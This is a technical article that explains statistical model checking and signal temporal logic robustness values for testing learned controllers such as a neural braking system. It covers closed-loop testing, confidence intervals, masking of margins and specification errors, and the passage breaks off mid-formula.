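# Statistical model checking and robustness values for testing learned systems against a specification

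## What is tested, and the two questions a test must answer

Statistical model checking (SMC) is a method for estimating how often a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers run the system many times under randomly chosen conditions, check each run against the requirement, and infer the probability of success from the results, with a stated limit on the statistical error. A robustness value measures how far a single run was from the borderline between meeting the requirement and failing it. The value is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not.

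Computer scientists developed both methods for protocols, circuits and control systems. Engineers now also use them on systems with a learned component, a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. An engineer can read a hand-written braking rule and work out what it will do on ice, but cannot do the same by reading the weights of a large network. For that reason, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, treat the AI systems they test as black boxes, running them in simulation and reasoning only from their behaviour.

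For example, a neural network might control a car's brakes as the car approaches another that has stopped in its lane. The gap between the cars must stay at least 2 metres for 10 seconds, and the speed must fall to 0.5 metres per second or less at some moment in that time. The speed requirement is needed because a car that starts far enough away can meet the gap requirement without braking. A car that starts 100 metres back and travels at a steady 5 metres per second is still 50 metres from the stopped car after 10 seconds.

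### The closed loop

The easiest way to test the braking network would be an open-loop test, in which a tester takes the network out of the car, feeds it gaps and speeds recorded from human drivers, and compares its braking with theirs. In a closed-loop test, the network's output controls the brakes, and the resulting speed and gap become its next input. If the network brakes a little late, it soon receives a smaller gap than the human drivers ever allowed, and a test on their recordings can't show how it behaves there. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, says that an open-loop test scores a controller on the situations the expert reached, while a closed-loop test scores it on the situations it brings about itself.

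Another, simpler reason to keep the loop closed is that the requirement is about the vehicle and its surroundings, not the network. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a rule that a test vehicle must not collide with pedestrians, which concerns the pedestrians as much as the vehicle. Likewise, a 2-metre gap depends on the positions of two cars on a road, and no single output of the network determines it.

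Research on self-driving cars suggests how far the two kinds of test can diverge. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven driving systems and found no significant correlation between open-loop error (the distance between the planned path and the human driver's) and the driving score in a simulator. The system with the lowest error, UniAD, had the second-worst driving score, 37.72 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error and the best score, 65.89. A missing correlation among only seven systems proves little by itself. But Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, ran their own simulations over several towns and found the link even weaker than earlier studies had reported. The reasons they give are small errors that compound, recordings in which almost nothing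 dangerous happens, and an error measure that can give the same score to a merge into an empty lane and a merge into an occupied one.

Newer open-loop scores, which check the planned path for collisions and progress, predict closed-loop driving much better. Across eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between one such score and closed-loop performance. However, SafeDrive, a system with dedicated collision avoidance, dropped from third place to fifth in closed-loop testing, which they attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Open-loop scores therefore look useful for screening candidates, but they do not show whether a particular car keeps the required 2-metre distance.

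### Traces, specifications and the test distribution

Each closed-loop run produces a trace, a record of the system's signals over time. For the braking car, the trace consists of two curves, the gap and the speed, over 10 seconds. A simulator records these curves as a table with one row per time step.

A specification states precisely what every acceptable trace must satisfy. Corso and colleagues quote one from aircraft collision avoidance: two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Ordinary English can express this, but engineers usually prefer a formal language because it removes ambiguity and lets a program evaluate thousands of traces. Without its time limit, the braking requirement would be "the car eventually slows down", which no finite trace can refute because the car might still slow down after the recording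 ends. Basic SMC needs a verdict on every run in finite time, and the 10-second window guarantees one.

The test distribution is the distribution from which testers draw each run's starting conditions, noise and inputs. For the braking car, it covers the initial gap and speed, the distance sensor's error and perhaps the road's grip. In a post on validating autonomous systems, the Stanford AI Lab also lists the weather and the behaviour of other road users, and notes that testers can build this distribution from expert knowledge or learn it from real-world data.

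The quantity of interest in SMC is the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run drawn from the test distribution satisfies the specification. It is a property of the controller, the specification and the test distribution together, not of the controller alone. Pomalapally and colleagues tested one neural driving controller against a rule that forbade it to stay below a slow-speed threshold for more than three consecutive time steps. The share of runs that satisfied the rule was 0.675 in 1,000 simulated runs along a straight road and through an intersection, but 0.431 in another 1,000 runs along a straight road, round a roundabout and through a curve.

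### Why sampled runs replace exhaustive checking

In the original form of model checking, a program builds a mathematical model of the system and examines every state the system can reach, rather than a sample of its behaviour. It either finds a violation or proves that there is none, and for a system with random behaviour it can compute the satisfaction probability directly. This is better than sampling where it works, but the number of states can make it impractical.

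Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues measured the problem on a standard puzzle in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (2004). Philosophers sit around a table with as many forks as philosophers, and each needs two forks to eat. A randomised protocol must ensure that whenever one is hungry, someone eventually eats. With 3 philosophers the model has 770 states, with 10 it has about 4 billion, and with 25 about 10^24. On a workstation with 512 megabytes of memory, PRISM, an established exact checker, needed 41 minutes for 25 philosophers and ran out of memory at 30. Hérault and colleagues' sampling program handled 100 philosophers on the same machine in about two hours and twenty minutes. It stored only one path at a time, and the number of runs depended on the requested accuracy, not the number of states. With only 3 philosophers, however, it took 35 seconds, while PRISM finished in under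 half a second. PRISM now offers both methods, and its manual page *Statistical model checking* recommends sampling for very large models on which normal checking is infeasible.

A braking car has infinitely many states even without a neural network, because its gap and speed are real numbers. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) point out in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* that model checking for systems of this kind is in most cases undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every instance. A neural network adds another difficulty, because the methods for proving properties of small networks scale badly to large ones.

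Sampling requires only a system that someone can run. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes the drawbacks. The guarantee is only probabilistic, since a thousand runs without a violation do not rule out a violation in the next one. A completed exhaustive check that finds no violation does rule one out, at least for the model it examined. High accuracy also requires many runs, and in the bound that Hérault and colleagues use, halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs. Testing whether a probability is above or below a threshold is also difficult when the true value is very close to that threshold.

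The remaining drawback, which is easier to overlook, is that SMC in its standard form requires a test distribution, even for matters on which the testers have no good evidence. For example, the driver of the stopped car may or may not roll backwards. An exhaustive checker can examine both cases without a probability for either, but a sampling program has to draw one or the other at some rate, and somebody must supply that rate.

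### Two probabilities in one sentence

SMC goes back to two papers. In 2002, Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, treated each simulated run as a pass or a fail and used a hypothesis test to decide whether the satisfaction probability reaches a chosen threshold. In 2004, Hérault and colleagues estimated the probability itself. Younes and Simmons described their verification as "probabilistic in two senses", and readers of test reports most often go wrong over the distinction between those senses.

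The guarantee in the 2004 paper shows both senses at once. Let *p* be the satisfaction probability, *N* the number of runs and *A* the number that satisfy the specification. If *N* is large enough, then

$$\text{Prob}\left(\,\left|\tfrac{A}{N} - p\right| \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The *p* inside the brackets is how often the car does what it should under the test distribution. The "Prob" outside them describes how reliable the test is. If testers repeated the whole campaign of *N* runs many times, the interval within ε of the estimate *A/N* would contain the true value *p* in at least a share 1 − δ of the campaigns. That share is the confidence level.

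Suppose that 970 of 1,000 simulated approaches satisfy the braking specification. At a confidence level of 95%, a standard interval for the satisfaction probability runs from roughly 0.96 to 0.98. Raising the confidence level to 99.9% with the same runs widens the interval but does not change how well the car brakes. If the testers retrain the network, the satisfaction probability may change, but the confidence level stays at 95% because they chose it. A high confidence level does not imply a good controller, since with enough runs a report could state at 99.99% confidence that a car fails about half the time.

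A subtler mistake is to read 95% confidence as a 95% chance that this particular interval contains the true value. Younes and Simmons, in the founding paper, are imprecise about a closely related point. They first require that, if a property holds, the test rejects it with probability at most α. A page later, they write the same guarantee as the probability that the property holds given that the test has rejected it. The design of a test can ensure only the first, because the second also depends on how plausible the property was before anyone ran the system.

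### How often, and by how much

Even a precisely known satisfaction probability reflects only whether runs pass or fail. If a car must stop at least 2 metres short of an obstacle, stopping 2.05 metres short counts the same as stopping 6 metres short, and stopping 1.95 metres short counts the same as crashing.

Fainekos and Pappas started from this loss of information. They plotted two signals that both satisfy the rule that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. The second signal satisfies it only narrowly, and when they added a little noise, it broke the rule. They proposed measuring how large a disturbance each signal can tolerate before the verdict changes. A year later Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated this measure for signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on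 real-valued signals over time, and added a companion measure of how far events could shift in time. They were concerned that the constants in a model of a physical system are often guesses or estimates, so a small correction to the model may change a verdict that has a tiny margin. The same concern applies to any simulator, since a car that keeps the required distance with 5 centimetres to spare in simulation may well not keep it on a real road.

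How often a system satisfies its specification and by how much are separate questions. Donzé and Maler note that a probability of satisfaction applies to a set of behaviours, each of which either satisfies the formula or does not. A robustness value describes one trace. Two braking controllers can both pass 970 of 1,000 runs while one usually leaves a gap just over the required 2 metres and the other leaves 5 metres. Their 30 failures can also differ, from gaps slightly under 2 metres to collisions at speed. A large average margin does not imply a high pass rate either, since a few hundred very cautious stops can outweigh several crashes in the average.

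Margins are harder to combine than pass-or-fail verdicts. The braking car passes if it meets both the gap requirement and the speed requirement. But its margin on the gap is in metres and its margin on the speed is in metres per second, and a single robustness value must combine both.

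## Writing the specification and scoring one run

A program can't compare a margin in metres with a margin in metres per second until someone specifies whether a run must meet both requirements or only one, and at what times. A formula in signal temporal logic (STL) specifies this, and the rules for computing the robustness value follow the formula's structure.

### The language

The smallest formula in STL is a predicate, an inequality on the signals' values at one moment. Each predicate has a function *h* that is positive when the inequality holds with some margin and negative when it fails. For "the gap is at least 2 metres", *h* is the gap minus 2. For "the speed is at most 0.5 metres per second", *h* is 0.5 minus the speed. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) builds every other formula from predicates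 and the constant "true" (⊤) with six operators.

Whenever φ₁ and φ₂ are formulas, ¬φ₁ ("not"), φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ("and") and φ₁ ∨ φ₂ ("or") are formulas too. So are **F** φ₁ ("eventually", with F for "finally"), **G** φ₁ ("always", with G for "globally") and φ₁ **U** φ₂ ("until"). Each of the letters **F**, **G** and **U** carries a time window *I* as a subscript, counted from the moment at which the formula applies. The braking requirement becomes

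$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}(\text{gap} \ge 2)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}(\text{speed} \le 0.5).$$

Any formula can be nested inside another. The rule from Fainekos and Pappas about a signal that drops to −10 is an "eventually" inside an "always". It requires that, at every moment, either the signal is above −10 or it reaches 10 during the next 2 time units. The time windows of nested formulas add up. If the rule applies throughout the first 10 seconds of a run and allows 2 seconds for recovery, the recording must last 12 seconds, because a drop at second 10 has until second 12 to recover.

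STL compares signals with fixed numbers and cannot store a value for later use. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that needs such storage, in which a signal must return to the value it had before a disturbance. The paper uses a richer logic with variables for values and times. The braking requirement does not need these variables.

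### From formula to number

A program computes the robustness value from the inside of the formula outwards, with one rule for each operator.

| Formula | When it holds | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| predicate | its inequality is true now | *h*, from the current signal values |
| not φ | φ fails | minus the value of φ |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | both hold | the smaller of the two values |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | at least one holds | the larger of the two values |
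| always φ | φ holds at every moment in the window | the smallest value of φ in the window |
| eventually φ | φ holds at some moment in the window | the largest value of φ in the window |

The margin of an "and" is the smaller of its two parts' margins, because it fails as soon as either part fails, while an "or" takes the larger margin because it fails only when both parts do. "Always" applies "and" across every moment in the window, so its margin is the smallest one in that window. "Eventually" applies "or" in the same way and takes the largest.

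In this example, the approach is almost over after 4 seconds and is sampled once per second. The window runs from 0 to 4 seconds instead of 0 to 10 to keep the arithmetic short.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 20 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Speed (m/s) | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Gap − 2 | 18 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 − speed | −9.5 | −6.5 | −3.5 | −1 | 0.2 |

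The gap clause is an "always", so its score is the smallest number in its row, 1.2. The speed clause is an "eventually", so its score is the largest number in its row, 0.2. An "and" joins the two clauses, so the run's score is the smaller of the two, 0.2. Chalupa and colleagues point out that this number has no direct physical meaning when the predicates have different units.

"Until" needs a nested rule. In the version that Fushimi and colleagues give,

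$$\rho(\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_I\,\varphi_2,\,t)=\max_{t_1\in t+I}\;\min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2,t_1),\;\min_{t_2\in[t,t_1]}\rho(\varphi_1,t_2)\Big),$$

where ρ is the robustness value. Suppose the car must stay at least 3 metres away until its speed has dropped to 2 metres per second. The program tries each sample as the moment *t*₁ at which the waiting ends. For each one it takes the smaller of two numbers: the speed margin at that moment, and the smallest gap margin up to then. For the five samples this gives −8, −5, −2, 0.5 and 0.2. The largest is 0.5, at second 3. Waiting until second 4 would improve the speed margin to 1.7, but by then the gap margin has shrunk to 0.2.

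Definitions of "until" differ on whether the gap must be large enough at the starting moment and at the moment the waiting ends, and this can change the score. Fushimi and colleagues include both moments. The basic "until" of Fainekos and Pappas leaves both out, so the gap at second 4 no longer counts against ending the wait there, and the same trace scores 1.0 instead of 0.5. Anyone comparing scores from two programs should check which version each uses.

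The robustness value also depends on the choice of *h*. "The gap is at least 2" and "the gap squared is at least 4" are the same requirement, but at a gap of 3.2 metres *h* is 1.2 for the first and 6.24 for the second. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this by defining a predicate's value as the distance between the signal's current value and the nearest value at which the predicate's truth changes. Many later papers use *h* itself, which gives the same result when *h* is the gap minus 2.

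In *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2022) scored six paths of a hospital robot against a longer formula. The robot must stay out of areas C and D throughout, reach A between times 1 and 2, and reach B at most one time unit later. The path that entered D scored −0.15, one that narrowly avoided D scored 0.01, and the other four scored 0.25.

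### What the sign proves

Fainekos and Pappas proved that a trace satisfies the formula if its robustness value is above zero and violates it if the value is below zero, a property called soundness. The proof starts with the predicates and works up through the formula. The value of an "and" is the smaller of its two parts' values, so if it is positive, both parts hold. The value of an "or" is the larger of the two, so if it is positive, at least one part holds and the "or" is true.

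A robustness value of exactly zero doesn't determine whether a run satisfies the specification. A gap of exactly 2 metres satisfies "at least 2" and violates "more than 2", yet both predicates have the value 0. Fushimi and colleagues define a predicate as true only when *h* is above zero, while Lindemann and colleagues also define it as true at zero.

A careless threshold can produce a score of exactly 0 in every successful run. Suppose the specification required a complete stop, written as "speed at most 0". A car that never reverses has no negative speeds, so its best possible score on that clause is 0, even if it stands still for the rest of the run. A threshold of 0.5 metres per second allows a positive score. For statistical model checking, the cautious convention is to count a zero as a fail.

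### How far a trace can move before the verdict changes

The size of the value carries information as well. Take the distance between two traces to be the largest difference between them in any signal at any moment. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, prove that

$$|\rho(x)-\rho(y)|\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert_\infty,$$

where *x* and *y* are traces, the right-hand norm is the distance just described, and *L* is a constant that depends on the predicates. This is the Lipschitz property. Both braking predicates are 1-Lipschitz: a change of 10 centimetres in the gap changes "gap minus 2" by exactly 10 centimetres. The operators add nothing to this. "Not" only reverses the sign, and the minimum or maximum of several numbers cannot move further than the number that moved most. So if every sample of the trace moves by at most *d*, the robustness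 value moves by at most *d*.

If every recorded gap and speed in the worked trace is off by at most 0.1, the true score lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the run still passes. By the same reasoning, soundness guarantees that every trace less than 0.2 away from the recorded one also satisfies the specification.

Predicates that combine signals can have a larger constant. For example, if the gap must be at least the distance the car covers in 2 seconds, *h* is the gap minus twice the speed. An error of 0.1 in each signal can change *h* by 0.3, so a score of 0.2 protects only against errors below about 0.07 in each.

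Fainekos and Pappas began with the true distance from a satisfying trace to the set of all violating traces, which they call the robustness degree. For a violating trace, the degree is the negative of the distance to the set of satisfying traces. A program can in principle find this distance for a finite recording by listing every pattern of true and false predicates over time, but two predicates and 100 samples give 4^100 patterns, about 10^60. The rules in the table need only a pass through the formula and the trace. Fainekos and Pappas call the result of these rules the robustness estimate and prove that its absolute value never exceeds the true distance.

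The computed margin can be smaller than the true one. In one of their examples, a signal stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal can move by 2 before it breaks the rule. But the program computes a margin of 1 for each range and returns the larger, which is also 1. In an extreme case, the rule is "at least 0 or at most 0", which no signal can break, yet the computed value at 0 is still 0. The error arises because the program scores each side of the "or" separately and doesn't account for values outside one range being allowed by the other. Rewriting the first rule as "between −2 and 2" removes the error in that example.

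Fainekos and Pappas also prove that the two numbers agree for a satisfied formula that uses only "and" and "always", with "not" applied only to individual predicates. The theorem does not cover the braking formula, which contains an "eventually". The numbers still agree on the worked trace, because the smallest change that breaks the specification raises the final speed by slightly more than 0.2.

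The error is on the safe side for a passing run, because the true margin is at least the reported one, but not for a failing run. A score of −0.5 means that the trace must change by at least 0.5 to pass, and it may have to change by more.

This guarantee does not yet establish that the car obeyed the rule, partly because a recording contains only samples and the signal could break the rule between them. Fainekos and Pappas show that the rule also holds between samples if the signal cannot move further between two samples than the computed value allows. The argument is simpler for the worked trace. The car ahead has stopped and the test car only rolls forward, so the distance between them never shrinks and then recovers between samples.

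The more serious limitation is that the Lipschitz property bounds how much the score changes when the trace changes, but not how much the trace changes when the road gets wetter or a sensor drifts. In a closed loop, a small early error can grow. For systems with known equations, Das and colleagues first bound how far a disturbance of a given size can push the trajectory, then compute a disturbance that the system can tolerate without breaking its specification. Engineers seldom have such a bound for a large neural controller. Without one, a score of 0.2 shows only that the recorded trace and traces close to it satisfy the specification.

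### Margins in time

A run can have a wide margin in metres and still be close to missing a deadline. Donzé and Maler's companion measure, time robustness, measures the margin in time. The 2023 paper *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* defines it as the largest shift of the trace, earlier or later, that leaves the verdict unchanged.

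The computation counts time steps instead of measuring distances. For each predicate, the program counts how many more steps its truth value lasts, either forwards or backwards in time, with a plus sign if it is true and a minus sign if it is false. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) gives a forward example in which a predicate that is true at steps 3, 4 and 5 and false at step 6 scores 2 at step 3. The minimum and maximum rules then combine these counts as before. The program counts steps backwards in time to find the margin against delay.

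In the worked trace, the speed first falls below 0.5 metres per second at second 4, the last moment of the shortened window. If the same curves came one second later, the speed at second 4 would be 1.5 metres per second and the run would fail. The run therefore has a margin of zero steps against delay, although it passes with 0.2 metres per second to spare. With the original 10-second limit, and a car that stays still after second 4, the margin would be 6 seconds. As before, a value of zero does not show whether the formula is true. In the 2021 paper's example, a formula scores 0 at two steps and is true at one and false at the other.

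Signals can also shift relative to each other, for example when the speed reading lags behind the gap reading. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) distinguishes a synchronous margin, in which all signals shift together, from an asynchronous one, in which each may shift by its own amount. The synchronous margin is easier to compute, but it is never smaller than the asynchronous one, so it may overstate how much delay in a single sensor the run can tolerate. If a passing run has an asynchronous margin of θ, then by the definition in *Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints* (2023) it still passes when each signal shifts by any amount up to θ in either direction. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) proposes a measure for cases where some predicates change early and others late, which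 one-directional measures do not cover.

Time robustness shifts recorded curves, so it doesn't predict what a slower controller would do, which only a new run can test. If the network began to brake one second later, the car would travel about 10 metres further before braking, and the final gap of 3.2 metres would be gone.

### When the formula is wrong

All of these guarantees apply to the formula, which may not express what the engineers meant. Extra runs do not correct a wrong formula, because they only narrow the interval around the pass rate for the wrong requirement.

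Ordinary sentences often have more than one formal reading. Fushimi and colleagues give the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The ban on A may apply to the whole task or only to the trip to C. A robot that drives through A to reach B violates the first reading but satisfies the second. Their translation program therefore returns a scored list of candidate formulas, so that a user can compare the behaviours each would allow.

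People may miss such errors when they read the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable to humans, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors. They gave 62 participants a grid game of capture the flag. Each participant saw 30 game positions, each with an STL specification for the blue team's movements, and judged whether every plan that met the specification would win. The possible answers were "valid", "invalid because no plan can meet it" and "invalid because blue can lose". The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

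Participants usually recognised valid specifications but usually missed those under which blue could lose. Translating the symbols into indented English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right.

A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether practice with examples would help. The 55 participants were adults, mostly from the general public. Each saw ten pairs of a specification and a map, and decided whether the specification guaranteed that the blue agent would win. The agent won if it reached a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a stationary red player. There were now only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The formulas contained 43 to 97 symbols, far more than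 the braking specification.

A control group answered without constructing any paths. Two other groups first had to construct paths that met the specification, either three winning paths to answer "valid" or one losing path to answer "invalid". A program checked one group's paths against the specification and rejected those that broke it, while the other group got no feedback.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
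|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| Paths without feedback | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Paths with feedback | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, and the groups did not differ significantly. These figures exclude eight participants who gave up and four who took part in a separate think-aloud session. In the group without feedback, 34% of the submitted paths broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. Paths that met the specification more often accompanied correct answers when the specification was valid, but wrong answers when it was invalid. A likely explanation is that participants found a few permitted paths that won and stopped looking for one that lost. One participant used a better method, which was to imagine a robot that was trying to get caught.

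Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was limited by its abstract game, its single session and the many complete novices among its participants. It also did not reproduce the bias towards "valid", since accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the specification was valid. Participants had to consider every trace that the formula permits, which is harder than checking whether one trace satisfies it, a check that a program does without error. But engineers must also consider every permitted trace when they approve a specification, so an accuracy of 65% is a reason not to rely on reading alone.

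### Letting a language model write it

Engineers can also ask a language model to translate a plain sentence into a formula. Most of the evidence concerns linear temporal logic (LTL), an older logic related to STL whose basic statements are true or false, with no numerical thresholds. *GinSign* (2025) scores translators separately on the structure of the operators and on the complete formula, in which each basic statement must also refer to the right thing in the system. A translator called Lang2LTL got every structure right on three benchmarks, but its accuracy on complete formulas was 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue and 38.8% for a warehouse. In the braking example, such an error would attach a correct "always" to the wrong distance sensor.

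Automatic checks catch few of these errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the program's formulas were grammatically correct, and 86.2% also passed checks that they were satisfiable and not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. The general-purpose models in the comparison did worse, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 15.4%, but those models date from 2024. By November 2026, *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) found that large cloud models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were accurate enough to use without fine-tuning. The 20 untuned models it ran locally were much less accurate.

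A translator can make more mistakes with STL. *ReasonSTL* (2026) lists what STL adds: real-valued signals, physical units, numerical thresholds and time conversions. If a simulator records ten samples per second and the checking program counts its windows in samples, the window [0, 10] covers one second of driving instead of ten. The formula looks right, but nearly every run will pass the gap clause.

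Examples expose such mistakes better than rereading does. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) formalised a standard set of dangerous traffic situations with the help of STL Debugger, a tool that generates signals from a draft formula so that the writer can see what the formula permits. Even people trained in logic found it useful. Hurley and colleagues suggest using the robustness value to choose the examples, by showing people a varied set of traces that barely satisfy the specification. For the braking car, one such trace would be a run in which the car slows briefly to 0.4 metres per second, then rolls on towards the stopped car and ends 2.1 metres away from it. This run passes with a score of 0.1. An engineer who wanted the car to stop and stay stopped would see from it that the speed clause needs an "always" inside its "eventually".

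## When the robustness value misleads

In the worked approach, the car finished 3.2 metres from the stopped car at 0.3 metres per second, and the run scored 0.2. If it had finished 2.3 metres away at the same speed, the margin on the gap would have dropped from 1.2 to 0.3, but the run would still have scored 0.2. The score is the smaller of the two margins, which is the speed margin in both cases, so the change in the gap does not affect it. Both verdicts are correct, so a pass rate computed from the signs is unaffected. The score can mislead when someone uses its size, for example to rank two controllers or to find the run that came closest to failure.

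### Units and masking

Researchers call this effect masking, because one clause's margin hides another's. Which clause stays hidden can depend on the units. If the simulator recorded speed in centimetres per second, the speed margin would be 20 instead of 0.2, and the run would score 1.2, the margin on the gap. A change of units can even reverse the order of two runs:

| Run | Gap margin | Speed margin | Score, speed in m/s | Score, speed in cm/s |
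|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.3 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The same problem arises with "or", which takes the larger of two margins. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, use the rule that whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute, the car must be going faster than 20 kilometres per hour. Written with an "or", the rule is that at every moment either the engine speed is at most 4,000 or the car's speed is above 20. At 3,000 revolutions per minute the engine's margin is 1,000, and no realistic change in the car's speed can affect the maximum. In revolutions per hour, the same margin would be 60,000. Zhang and colleagues point out that most industrial specifications have this form, in which a trigger must be followed by a response. They also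 note that adding and multiplying margins instead of taking the maximum and minimum does not help, and they doubt that any fixed pair of operators would.

Masking can occur even when the numbers are small. Suppose the specification for a five-gear car requires a gear below 6 and a speed below 130. The gear clause can never fail, but its margin in fifth gear is only 1, so the score stays at 1 for every speed up to 129.

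### Scaling the margins

The simplest remedy is to divide each predicate's margin by a fixed positive scale *s* before comparing them:

$$\rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2)=\min\left(\frac{h_1}{s_1},\frac{h_2}{s_2}\right).$$

*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) gives the example of a robot whose position, between 0 and 10, must exceed 5 while its battery charge, between 0 and 100, must exceed 30. The unscaled score is the smaller of the two margins, so at position 6 it is 1 for any whole-number charge from 31 to 100. Dividing each margin by its signal's range gives a score of 0.1 at a charge of 80 and 0.01 at 31. The scaled score is still sound, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change a margin's sign.

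For a test of safety margins, each signal's measurement error may be a more useful scale than its range, since a gap of 2 metres is no less important when the sensor can read up to 200 metres. With errors of 0.5 metres and 0.05 metres per second, the worked run has a margin of 2.4 errors for the gap and 4 for the speed, so the gap is the tighter clause. The minimum still gives the margin of only one clause, whatever the scale.

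Scaling the final score is riskier than scaling the individual margins. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) gives the example of a car that must either stay below a speed of 50 for the first 10 seconds or exceed 2,700 engine revolutions at some point in the first 30. The car's speed never exceeds 5 in the first 10 seconds, which gives a margin of 45, and its engine reaches only 1,000 revolutions, which gives −1,700. The "or" takes the larger value, 45. Since the engine can reach 4,800 revolutions, the largest margin either predicate can produce is 2,100. Dividing 45 by 2,100 gives about 0.02, which wrongly suggests that the car almost broke the rule.

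Effective-range scaling tracks which predicate supplied the final robustness value and divides that value by the largest margin the predicate can have. In this example, the largest margin is 50, for a car standing still, and the scaled score is 0.9. The method scores every failing run as 0, which suits a search for any violation but removes all information about how severe a failure was.

It also does not prevent masking, because the program selects the predicate before scaling. Suppose the gap in the braking example can be up to 100 metres, so its largest margin is 98. The program selects the speed margin of 0.2 and divides it by its maximum of 0.5, which gives 0.4. It ignores the gap margin, even though that margin is only about 1% of its maximum. If the gap margin then fell to just under 0.2, the divisor would change from 0.5 to 98 and the score would drop suddenly from 0.4 to 0.002.

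### One decisive instant

The minimum and maximum also discard most of the recording. Under "eventually", a car that slows to 0.3 metres per second for a single sample scores the same as one that reaches that speed and holds it. Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024) call this dependence on a single moment "locality" in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*.

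Locality matters most when a program tries to improve or worsen a run in small steps. Such a program uses the gradient, which describes how the score responds to a small change in each number. When the score is a minimum over samples, the gradient is zero for every sample except the decisive one, and it jumps when another sample becomes decisive. A smooth approximation removes the jump but not necessarily the locality. Uzun and colleagues planned a path of nine points from (0, 0) to (8, 0), with steps of at most 1.5 and at least one point inside a circle. On the initial path, the second point was nearest to the circle. With a smooth approximation close to the exact score, the optimiser moved almost nothing but that point, which could not reach the circle because it had to stay within 1.5 of the start. The final path failed, although other points could have reached the circle.

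### Between the samples

Sampling can miss a violation that occurs between two samples. If a signal changes by at most *L* per second and is sampled every Δ seconds, it can fall at most *L*Δ/2 below the lower of two neighbouring samples, because it must fall and recover within Δ seconds. For a gap that can change by 10 metres per second, sampling once per second could miss a dip of 5 metres, far more than the margin of 1.2. Sampling every tenth of a second reduces this to 0.5 metres. The worked trace is safe from such dips, but they can occur in a test where other cars cut in and out.

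The sampled score can therefore be too high by up to *L*Δ/2 for an "always", and too low by up to the same amount for an "eventually", since the best moment may also fall between samples. Joining the samples with straight lines, as Chalupa and colleagues do for illustration, does not reveal a dip between samples, because a line segment never goes below its lower end.

Testers can compensate for unseen dips between samples by tightening the requirement. *Unfolding Continuous Time* (2026) defines an ε-strengthening of a formula, whose robustness is lower than the original's by ε. If ε is the largest possible unseen dip, here 0.5 metres, the gap clause would require at least 2.5 metres at every sample. Optimisers have fewer ways to compensate. Uzun and colleagues checked their specifications only at the sampled points, and the technique they cite for enforcing constraints between points covers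 only the "always" operator.

### Averages and smooth approximations

Several researchers have replaced the minimum and maximum altogether. Mehdipour and colleagues use averages. After scaling all signals to between −1 and 1, they score an "and" of *m* clauses with values η₁ to η_m as

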